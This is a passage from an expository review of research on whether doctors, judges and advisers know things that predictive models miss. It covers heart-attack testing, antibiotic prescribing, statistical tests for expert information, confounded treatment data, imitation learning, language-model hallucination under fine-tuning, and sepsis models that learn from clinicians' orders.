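### Heart attacks in the emergency department

Neither experiment had doctors examine patients in person. Hospital records cover visits where doctors did, but researchers have to infer what the doctors knew. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital. They trained a model on past records to predict which patients would turn out to have a blocked coronary artery if tested. The doctors could also see how a patient looked, hear what she said, and read her electrocardiogram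 (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

The researchers used the model only to identify groups of patients whom doctors might be misjudging, then checked what had happened to those patients.

The researchers first examined patients whom doctors had tested even though the model rated their risk as low. If the doctors had noticed something alarming, many of those tests should have found a blockage. Tests found one in about 1% of the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% of the tenth with the highest. The researchers estimated that 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life gained.

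Untested patients are harder to judge because nobody knows what a test would have found, a problem called selective labels. Here the doctors clearly did know things that the model didn't. If its predictions were right, the high-risk patients who went untested had 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as the doctors had found in the same sample. When the researchers added ECG data for the patients who had it, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. Testing everyone the original model flagged would have wasted a great many tests.

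But the ECG doesn't justify every decision not to test. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event or death within 30 days is above 2%. Among untested patients, 15.6% of the group with the highest predicted risk had such an event, as did 6.8% of the next group. Together, these two groups make up under 1% of untested patients.

Doctors who recognised the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and guides other care. Among high-risk untested patients who never had an ECG, 4.3% had an event. Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients, so they had not applied any special knowledge of the heart to them.

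Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts, since some teams ordered more tests than others and patients don't choose which team they get. More testing made no detectable difference on average, but for patients at high predicted risk, arriving during the shifts with the most testing reduced deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

That is a surprisingly large effect. By one of the paper's measures, those shifts tested high-risk patients only about 3 points more often than the shifts that tested least, so nearly every extra test would have had to save a life to account for it. According to the paper, this measure understates how much shifts differ, and another of its estimates gives a much wider gap. Even so, chance or other differences in care may explain part of the result, so its direction is easier to believe than its size.

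The doctors gave roughly the right weight to the facts they used but missed many small ones. A simple model with 49 variables predicted their decisions best, while predicting the blockages took 224. The doctors also tested too many patients with chest pain, the symptom people associate with heart attacks. Seeing a patient clutch his chest is far more vivid than reading about it in a record, and doctors may give it too much weight for that reason.

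### Antibiotics in Danish clinics

Urinary tract infections offer a cleaner test of what doctors can learn from a consultation. A laboratory can determine whether a patient has a bacterial infection, but the result takes about three days, and the doctor usually has to decide on antibiotics before then. Because the result arrives whether or not she prescribed them, researchers can check decisions to prescribe as well as decisions not to, among patients whose samples went to the laboratory.

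*Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023) used 36,972 such consultations at 175 clinics. Its model had data on each patient's medical and prescription history, age, work, income and family, but not on symptoms or the results of tests done in the clinic. Some of that missing information would be hard to record. For example, "pain" means little until a doctor has asked where it is, when it started and how bad it is.

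The doctors prescribed antibiotics in 39% of consultations, close to the share of patients with bacterial infections, but they often gave the drugs to the wrong patients. In a simulation, a rule based only on the model's predictions cut prescriptions by 8.9% and unnecessary ones by 22.7%. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2019), an earlier version of the research, simulated making some patients wait for the laboratory result and treating others at once. The policy cut antibiotic use by 7.4% without treating fewer bacterial infections.

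Part of the 8.9% comes from the rule putting a different weight on antibiotic resistance than doctors' choices imply, rather than from better diagnosis. A doctor with a patient in pain may prescribe even when the probability of infection is fairly low, and would still do so with a perfect forecast of the risk. Ribers and Ullrich found that giving doctors the predictions would improve their choices but wouldn't reduce prescribing unless doctors also had a reason to prescribe less. They simulated doctors who make good use of the predictions, which looks optimistic given the survey of Danish doctors.

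The clinics differed in how well they used evidence missing from the data. Those that did more testing on the spot used it better, and older doctors tended to use it worse.

### Where the extra evidence pays

A clinician's evidence helps most when the record is missing something closely tied to the disease. The ECG is the clearest example in these studies, since it changed the predicted risk of nearly every patient who had one. In the X-ray experiment, the AI already had the most important evidence, the image, so the history had less to add.

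A bedside sign is also more likely to change the decision when the advisor's estimate is already close to the treatment threshold. The sign that raised a 30% risk to 72% would raise a 2% risk only to 11%, far too low to justify the treatment. Consistent with this, the radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident that nothing was wrong. Rambachan's judges also made their clearest mistakes with defendants whose records clearly indicated low or high risk.

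But the clinician may still have something to add when a model's prediction is confident. The emergency department model gave high risk estimates to some untested patients whose ECGs would have lowered those estimates. It had learned to predict blockages from patients whom doctors chose to test, and the untested patients differed in ways its data didn't record.

Finally, a doctor who could have examined the patient but didn't has no more evidence than the advisor. The emergency doctors could have ordered an ECG for any of the patients they overlooked, and the Danish clinics that did more tests were better at using information missing from the records. Better doctors may simply test more, so the Danish result doesn't prove that the tests made the difference.

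## How can one tell whether an expert knows something the model does not?

An expert who predicts worse than a model may still have information the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an invented forecasting task. The outcome is the sum of a recorded factor X (between −2 and 2), an unrecorded factor U (between −1 and 1) and luck. An algorithm makes the best possible forecast from X alone. The expert sees both factors but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and her forecasts also vary at random. Her average squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. Even a model of her own habits, like the "predicted judge" in the bail research, would predict better than she does. But an algorithm that used her forecasts as well as X could reduce its error to about 1.2, because she is the only source of information about U.

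So comparing accuracy won't settle the matter. What counts is whether her judgements still track the outcome among cases with the same record.

### Swapping decisions between matched patients

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. Only the one she admitted needs hospital care. She may have been lucky, but if doctors consistently get this right across many such pairs, they must be using something outside the record. An algorithm that sees only the record could not do the same, because it would have to treat both patients alike.

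Alur and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test:

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Count the expert's errors in the real data.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions, leaving the records and outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled versions in which the expert makes fewer errors than she really did, with ties settled at random.

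If the expert uses only the record, plus some noise unrelated to the outcome, then each patient in a pair was as likely to receive the other's decision as their own. The shuffled data should then look like the real data, and her real error count should not be unusually low.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit or discharge each patient. Many hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help with this decision. The score runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a doctor can easily ask about.

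The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of going home. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. Their decisions matched the outcome in 55% of cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases and would have caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. The score therefore looks at least as good as the doctors' judgment.

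The test used 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. Swapping the two patients' decisions would change nothing in 956 pairs, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent home the one who didn't. A fair coin would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a billion tries. The result doesn't depend on how anyone weighs a missed bleed against a needless admission, because a swap in any of the 44 pairs adds or removes one of each.

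That rules out luck, but the difference could also come from how bad outcomes are counted. An admitted patient counts as a bad outcome if a specialist performs a procedure, while a patient at home counts only if she dies or comes back. Some people who would have had a procedure in hospital may recover at home, so even doctors who admitted patients at random would look well informed. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on procedures, and that their data include patients who returned to the same hospital system. This explanation could account for the whole 42-to-2 split only if roughly nine in ten of the bad outcomes among admitted patients would disappear if those patients went home. That seems unlikely for urgent procedures, so the doctors probably knew something the score left out.

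### When no two records match

So many patients match exactly because the score sorts laboratory results into a few bands. No two patients in the study are identical on the raw values.

Pairing cases that match only approximately can produce false positives. If one patient's blood pressure is slightly lower than the other's, the doctor may tell the two apart by that alone, and swapping her decisions will make it look as if she had private evidence. The researchers simulated 500 cases with three continuous inputs and an expert who had no private evidence. When they forced every case into a pair, the test wrongly indicated private evidence in every run.

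Keeping only the closest pairs reduces false alarms but makes real expertise harder to detect. In another simulation with 25 pairs, the expert had to order about three-quarters of them correctly for the test to detect her expertise 80% of the time. With 150 pairs, 60% was enough. Every pair in that simulation was informative, whereas only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients were. A hospital with a few hundred cases could easily get a negative result even if its doctors know a great deal.

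Matching patients on the model's prediction instead makes pairs much easier to find. In the bleeding data, out of 1,000 pairs with equal scores, 36 favoured the doctors and 3 went against them. But this supports a weaker conclusion, because the doctors may be using facts in the record that the score handles badly.

### Groups that no model can split

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical pairs with indistinguishable groups. An indistinguishable group is a set of cases within which no model in a given class can predict the outcome appreciably better than a constant. The class might be eight particular programs, or every decision tree up to a certain size. Formally, for every model f in the class,

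|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group,

where α is a small number. The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero if a model's predictions have no linear relationship with the outcome.

If there are only a few models, one can easily find the groups by running every model on every case and grouping cases that get the same output from each model. Each model's output is then constant within a group, so its covariance with the outcome there is zero.

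A class with infinitely many models needs a different method. The algorithm starts with a rough forecast and searches for a model in the class that would better predict the cases sharing a forecast. If it finds one, it uses that model to revise the forecast, and it repeats this until no model in the class offers more than a tiny improvement. The cases that share a final forecast form a group.

The algorithm then corrects the expert's judgement separately in each group. Using the group's past cases, it fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from her judgement Ŷ, a number between 0 and 1. For a new case, it uses X to find the group and applies that group's line to her judgement. If her judgement has been uninformative in the group, the line is flat and the forecast is the group's average outcome.

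Alur and colleagues prove that in every group, and for every model f in the class,

(squared error of the fitted line) + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ (squared error of f) + 2α.

Apart from the small allowance 2α, the expert's judgement therefore cuts the squared error by at least four times the squared covariance. The proof starts from a constant forecast equal to the group's average, whose squared error is the variance of Y. Fitting a line to the expert's judgement Ŷ reduces that error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ), a standard fact about regression. Because Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

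The models can't do much better than the constant. The squared error of f is Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f), plus the squared difference between the averages of Y and f. Only the covariance term can bring the error below Var(Y). By the group's definition, the covariance is at most α, so the error can be at most 2α below Var(Y).

For example, take 100 patients whom the models can't tell apart, half of them with a disease. A doctor says "yes" to 40 of the 50 who have it and to 20 of the 50 who don't. If we treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as 0%, she is wrong 30 times, for a mean squared error of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for everyone. But 67% of the patients she says "yes" to have the disease, compared with 25% of the others, and forecasting those two figures instead reduces the error to 0.208. The covariance between her answers and the disease is 0.10,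 so by the theorem the gain over forecasting 50% must be at least 0.04, and it is 0.042.

### Where eight algorithms agreed

The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority vote of five radiologists was treated as the correct answer, and three other radiologists did the same task as the algorithms. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

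In 148 of the X-rays, every algorithm's answer was "present". One radiologist still recognised 42.9% of the true negatives in this group, while correctly identifying 84.0% of the true positives. The published percentages for all three radiologists fit a group of 106 positive and 42 negative X-rays, which gives these counts:

| Reader | True negatives recognised (of 42) | True positives missed (of 106) | Total errors |
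|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 |

Letting a radiologist overrule the algorithms here would reduce the number of errors by at most one, but the radiologists' answers are still informative. The condition is present in 72% of the group, in 79% of the cases where the first radiologist says "present", and in 49% of those where she says "absent". With the fitted correction, her answers would cut the squared error by about 8%, from 0.203 to 0.187.

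Whether an 8% gain matters depends on the decision. Agarwal and colleagues inferred that their median radiologist had a 33% threshold for follow-up. By that threshold, patients at 49% and 79% both need follow-up, so the radiologist's opinion would never change the decision in this group.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure that takes this into account. It is the best payoff achievable using the AI's predictions and the human's decisions together, minus the best payoff from the predictions alone. Unlike a p-value, which shows whether the human's judgement contains anything new, this measure shows how much the new information can improve the payoff for a particular decision. In the X-ray group, with a 33% threshold, it would be zero.

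The answer key again consists of other radiologists' opinions, so part of the first radiologist's apparent skill could just be agreement with them. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for two of the four other conditions they examined and had too few cases to tell for the remaining two.

### Which bleeding patients need the doctor's opinion?

Matched pairs can show that doctors know something the model does not, but not which patients that knowledge helps with. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind the matched-pair test, uses the bleeding data again. The sample of 2,893 patients contained 669 different combinations of the nine inputs. Most combinations were shared by only a handful of patients, far too few to judge the doctors separately for each one.

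They then looked for groups that no decision tree could split using up to three questions in a row. This left only seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still tracked the outcomes within some of them.

Using the doctors' decisions reduced the squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, among the 724 patients the researchers had set aside for testing. The improvement was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that these doctors admitted nearly everyone, so an admission reveals little about how worried the doctor was. A discharge is much more informative, but rare. Asking doctors for a probability might reveal more of what they know.

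A hospital could also use the groups to decide when to rely on a doctor's judgement. For each group, it could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the choice to the doctor. One policy automated decisions only for the highest-risk group, and its results matched the doctors' exactly because they had admitted all those patients anyway. Another left one group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It reduced the share of low-risk patients admitted unnecessarily from 77.0% to 53.6%, but also reduced the share of bad outcomes caught from 99.7% to 97.4%.

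If about 42% of the test patients had bad outcomes, as in the full data, the second policy would avoid roughly 100 needless admissions and send home about seven more patients who needed care. Guidelines call for catching at least 99% of patients who need care, so the policy would not be acceptable in practice. The figures may also be optimistic, because the researchers compared all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients.

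### Extra evidence or a better reading?

An expert may do well within a group of cases that the models can't distinguish because she has seen something outside the record or noticed something in it that the models missed. The test can't show which explanation is right. In the X-ray study, the radiologists saw only the X-rays, so any real advantage must have come from reading them better.

Exact matching gets closer to an answer, but the result depends on what counts as the record. Two patients in the same haemoglobin band can have different haemoglobin levels, and the doctor could see the exact figures. When Alur and colleagues matched on raw values, the closest 1,000 pairs still split 36 to 6 in the doctors' favour, so the bands probably don't explain the doctors' whole advantage. But the hospital's computer may contain facts the score never uses, such as a prescription for blood thinners.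 After a positive result, a hospital should check what else it has on file before concluding that only the doctor could have known.

### When the decision changes the outcome

These tests assume that the expert's decision is a forecast that doesn't affect the outcome. That is true when a radiologist reads an X-ray, since the radiologist's opinion doesn't affect whether the patient has a collapsed lung, but it isn't true of a college adviser, whose job is to change what happens to the student.

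Suppose an adviser assigns tutoring by coin toss, and the tutoring raises grades. Among students with identical records, those with tutors will do better, so the adviser will pass the test without knowing anything about the students. Suppose another adviser can tell which students are in trouble and gives them exactly the help they need to catch up. Their grades end up the same as those of other students with the same records, so the test finds nothing. If the help only partly works, her students will do worse than those others, and she may appear to be harming them.

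*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon et al., 2025) proves that, without further assumptions, records of X, actions and outcomes can't establish that an expert chose a helpful action *because* of something she alone knew. Among people with the same X, a correlation between action and outcome shows only that the action affected the outcome, that unrecorded evidence influenced the action, or both.

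The researchers applied a version of the matched-pair test to an advising programme at Georgia State University, where a randomised trial had already found that the programme raised grades and graduation rates. Advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave at 5,269 meetings. Five kinds passed the test. The researchers then read the advisers' notes to see what had guided them. The notes often mentioned money problems, career plans or personal circumstances missing from the administrative data. In one case, a student couldn't walk long distances because of a medical condition, so the adviser found classes in buildings close together.

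The notes make it much more believable that the advisers used private evidence. They can't show that the evidence made the help more effective, because tutoring might have worked just as well for students chosen at random. A college could assign some of the help at random and test whether it benefits the students advisers would have picked more than it benefits others.

### Having evidence and combining it with advice

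A positive result shows that an expert's judgement contains something the model could use, but not that she will use the model well. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, note that people routinely fail to do better with a model's help even when its predictions contain useful information. The radiologists who double-counted the AI's evidence are one example. Guo and colleagues' measure assumes ideal use of both sources, so it gives an upper limit on what a real team could gain.

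Advice can also hide the expertise that a test is meant to detect. If a doctor starts to follow the score, patients with the same score will get the same decision, and hardly any informative pairs will remain, even though she sees as much at the bedside as before. A hospital that wants to keep testing its doctors therefore needs to record some of their judgements before they see the advice.

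## Can a model learn from records that leave out what the expert saw?

How much a missing fact matters depends on what the developer asks the model to predict. The same omission may do little harm to a forecast of a patient's outcome but reverse the model's advice on how to treat her.

### Outcomes that everyone can see

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and half of them also have a sign that only the doctor can see. Patients with the sign deteriorate 60% of the time, and those without it 20% of the time. If the hospital finds out what happened to all 100, the model's data will include 30 + 10 = 40 patients who deteriorated, and it will forecast 40%, the correct average for that record.

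The average is right only while the share of patients with the sign stays the same. In a hospital where 80% of such patients had the sign, the right forecast would be 52%, but the new patients' records wouldn't show the difference. The forecast also depends on how doctors treated the patients in the data. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, point out that a prognosis assumes a particular standard of care. If doctors already rescue most patients with the sign, the data will show a low risk, and a doctor who withheld treatment for that reason would be misreading the data.

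### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Now suppose the same figures describe 100 defendants and their risk of offending if released. The judge sees the sign, detains everyone who has it, and releases the other 50, of whom 10 offend. A model trained on those outcomes estimates a 20% risk for defendants with this record, although the true average is 40%. More cases from the same judge would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 40%.

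The 20% figure is right only for the defendants this judge releases. A court that let the model decide and released all 100 would expect 20 offenders and get 40. If the judge kept the decision but released someone with the sign because of the 20% figure, that person's actual risk would be 60%.

The judge's skill causes the model's error. If she had chosen which 50 people to jail by coin toss, the released half would have had the same mix as the jailed half, and the model would have learned 40%. The error can also go the other way. The emergency department model learned from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, so it overestimated the risk of untested patients.

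Without any assumption about the people in jail, anywhere from none to all 50 of them might have offended. Adding the 10 known offenders puts the true risk between 10% and 60%.

### What a treatment achieves

Worse, unobserved confounding can make a good treatment look harmful. Suppose another 100 patients have identical records that leave out how severe each case is, though their doctors can see it.

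| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Death rate without treatment | 60% | 20% |
| Death rate with treatment | 40% | 10% |
| Number the doctors treat | 40 | 10 |

Among the 50 treated patients, 16 severe cases and 1 mild case die, or 34%. Among the 50 untreated patients, 6 severe cases and 8 mild cases die, or 28%. Treated patients die more often, although treatment lowers the risk for both severe and mild cases. Treating everybody instead of nobody would reduce deaths among the 100 patients from 40 to 25.

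A model that compared treated and untreated patients would advise against treatment. If the doctors followed this advice, deaths would rise from 31 to 40. In this example, the advisor doesn't need to know how severe a case is to give good advice, because treatment is right for everyone. But because the records leave out severity, the comparison leads the model to the wrong conclusion.

More data won't help, because different sets of treatment effects can produce exactly the same records, as Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020) prove for a simple class of models in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*. In their example, privacy rules have removed patients' social and economic circumstances from a file of chemotherapy plans, though those circumstances may have affected both the dose and the result.

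### Copying the expert

A developer might give up on estimating effects and train the model to imitate the doctors instead. In the example, the doctors treated half of the patients with this record, so the model treats half too. But it can't distinguish severe cases from mild ones, so on average it treats 25 of each, whereas the doctors treated 40 severe and 10 mild cases.

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example in which leaving out what the expert saw leads to worse decisions. All the patients have the same record. For half of them, treatment is worth 2 points and doing nothing is worth 0. For the other half, treatment is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth 1. The doctor can tell the halves apart fairly well and chooses the better option 80% of the time in each.

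| Policy | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.2 |
| Treat everyone | 1.0 |
| Treat a random half, like an imitator | 0.75 |
| Treat no one | 0.5 |

The imitator does worse than a rule that ignores the doctor. The records are misleading here too, this time in the treatment's favour. Of the patients the doctor treated, 80% were people who gain 2 points, so treated patients gained 1.6 on average. A developer who assumed that everyone would gain that much would replace the doctor's decisions, which are worth 1.2, with a treat-everyone rule worth only 1.0.

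Copying worked much better for the New York bail judges, because most of what their imitator threw away was noise.

Research on causal imitation learning examines when it is safe to copy a better-informed expert. Roughly, the imitator needs to see every fact that influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome, or a recorded substitute for it. If a doctor treats fewer patients when the clinic is busy, and busyness doesn't otherwise affect patients' outcomes, the imitator loses nothing by not knowing how busy the clinic was. If she responds to breathlessness, the imitator can use the breathing rate in the chart, provided it captures the breathlessness she saw. But the records alone can't confirm that either condition holds.

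The expert's choices may still be a useful starting point. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a teacher who knows things about her pupils that the file omits. If teachers only ever use two of ten methods with pupils who have a given record, a system teaching a new pupil with that record can try those two first and see which works. This assumes that the teachers chose well rather than out of habit. It also assumes that the hidden fact stays the same while the system experiments, which is reasonable for a pupil over a school year but not for a bail decision that a court makes once.

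### Taking its own choice as evidence

An imitator can also draw false conclusions from what it has just done. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

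The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a 50% chance. When the expert opens box 1, the model forecasts a prize with certainty. This is correct because the expert's informed choice reveals where the prize is.

Then the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random, puts that choice into the same calculation and again forecasts a prize with certainty. The correct figure is 50%. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the model has used

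P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1,

which holds when the expert opens the box. It should have used

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½,

where "do" marks an action that someone took without knowing θ. The model can still learn from what comes out of the box. If it's a frog, the prize must be in the other one.

Ortega and colleagues distinguish this error from confounding in the data. Confounding misleads anyone who infers an effect directly from the records, whereas this error arises only when the model acts and then treats its own action as the expert's. Avoiding it requires knowing what causes what. For example, if someone placed the prize *after* seeing which box the model had picked, the model's choice could be evidence about the contents.

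The same thing could happen to a language model trained on doctors' notes, where the words "start antibiotics" usually come from someone who has seen a sick patient. If the doctor types them, the model is right to infer that the patient looks ill. If the model wrote them a few lines earlier, they add no information about the patient, but the most likely next text still describes a sick person. The two-box example proves that this mistake is possible, but not how often current assistants make it.

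### Training on answers the model can't know

In experiments, language models have made something close to the imitator's half-and-half guess. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave a model extra training on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. For subjects already familiar to the model, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For unfamiliar subjects, the researchers used only questions whose answer was B or C, half of each. On new questions, the model answered sensibly when the subject was familiar, and the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to answering B half the time and C half the time.

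When a model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still reduce its training error by learning which answers are common for such questions. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess".

Training can change the guess. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to new questions it couldn't answer. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model gave the reply equally often whether or not it knew the answer. Rewards had a similar effect. With 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it abstained, since answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

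A developer could do the same for an advisor by replacing the expert's choice with "this depends on what you can see" wherever a fact missing from the record decided the case. But someone would first have to find those cases, which aren't marked in the record.

Later research has complicated the related claim that teaching a model new facts makes it worse at recalling those it had already learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that errors rise in proportion to the number they learn. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on familiar facts that weren't in the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points, but it didn't fall when the training contained no new facts.

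The main cause of these mistakes seems to be interference between similar facts, rather than a general habit of answering whether or not the model knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models facts about invented things. Models started making mistakes about real things when the invented ones had realistic names, such as a made-up city, but there was almost no harm when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. A general habit of answering should have done damage in both cases. Penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few familiar facts late in training also helps.

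This doesn't overturn the blind-guess result. Kaplan and colleagues counted only mistakes on questions the model had previously got right, while Kang and colleagues also looked at questions it had never been able to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The Kaplan and Kang experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and tested general knowledge. Applying their results to a sign at the bedside is an analogy, though the reason for guessing is the same.

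### When the doctor's suspicion is in the record

Part of what the doctor saw may reach the record indirectly. She thinks a patient looks wrong and orders a blood culture, which is recorded in the chart. The model has learned that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so its score goes up. The doctor takes the high score as confirmation of her suspicion, even though her own order helped raise it.

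Suppose patients with a given chart have a 5% risk of sepsis, and what a clinician sees raises it to 20%. If the model has learned exactly what her orders mean, it will also move from 5% to 20% based on those orders. If she then treats the model's estimate as separate evidence, she will multiply the odds by 4.75 a second time and end up at 54%.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, separate this from ordinary data leakage, where information from the future gets into a model's inputs. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a typical case of leakage, in which models predict events during a hospital stay from diagnosis codes that staff finalise only after the patient has gone home. A blood culture order, by contrast, is already in the chart when the model runs, so a check for future information won't catch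 it. But patients nobody is worried about yet won't have an order in their charts, and an early warning would help them most.

Doctors' actions alone can predict a great deal. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only patient and provider details and the first day's billing entries, which show what staff did but contain no test results or vital signs. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.95 for the best published models with full records. The timing of a test can also be informative. Patients with a *normal* white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour have lower three-year survival than patients with abnormal counts, presumably because somebody was worried enough to order the test.

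The comparison isn't exact, since the full-record results came from two other hospitals. It shows that doctors' actions are enough for good predictions, but not that full-record models rely on them. Still, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such reliance could confuse a doctor. She might order a test because she suspects something serious, then rule it out when the result is normal. The model would still predict a high risk because she ordered the test, so she would start looking for a danger that only her earlier worry had suggested.

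### The sepsis alerts

The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model's first version, whose inputs included antibiotics, on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a common check for sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers therefore calculated the AUROC with different cut-off times and compared the model with a simple one of their own that left out doctors' orders.

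| Predictions counted | Epic model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The Epic model was no better than chance before anyone had acted. About 5% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis, the same rate as among all patients.

The model without orders fell by 0.09 over the same period, which suggests that much of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47, came from the harder task of predicting earlier with less data. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and an early cut-off leaves less time for a high score. The Epic model's additional fall of 0.06 is better evidence that it depended on what doctors were doing. This evidence is still rough because,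 as Yang and colleagues point out, moving the cut-off changes which patients and predictions are in the comparison.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model's first version alerted staff in two county emergency departments a median of 0 minutes before sepsis began.

The second version of the sepsis model looks much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and dropped only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when predictions were cut off at the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

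Doctors at those four systems were receiving the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts without showing doctors its alerts. Using Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis, they found that performance did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order.

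That could mean the model was relying on lactate orders, or that the cut-off left a sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 with no cut-off. Precision also rose after the lactate cut-off, which would be surprising if the model had only lost its best predictor. On balance, the second version seems to give some warning before doctors act.

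But suspicion also affects what counts as sepsis. The definition in both studies requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom no one suspected of having sepsis or treated for it is recorded as not having had it. This is the selective-labels problem again, and changing the model's inputs won't fix it. The defined onset time may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and wanted to start antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the onset time under this definition.

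Removing orders from a model's inputs may not remove the signs of clinicians' suspicion, because a worried nurse also takes the patient's temperature more often. Yang and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether a model detects a problem before doctors do. Reviewers see only what was in the chart at a given time, such as 6 a.m. on the third day after surgery, and judge whether something was already visibly wrong. They don't know what later happened to the patient. The researchers can then check whether the model's signal came after that point and before the doctors reacted.

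A score that reflects one doctor's suspicion can still help a colleague who hasn't seen the patient, provided she knows where it came from.

### Random assignment and instruments

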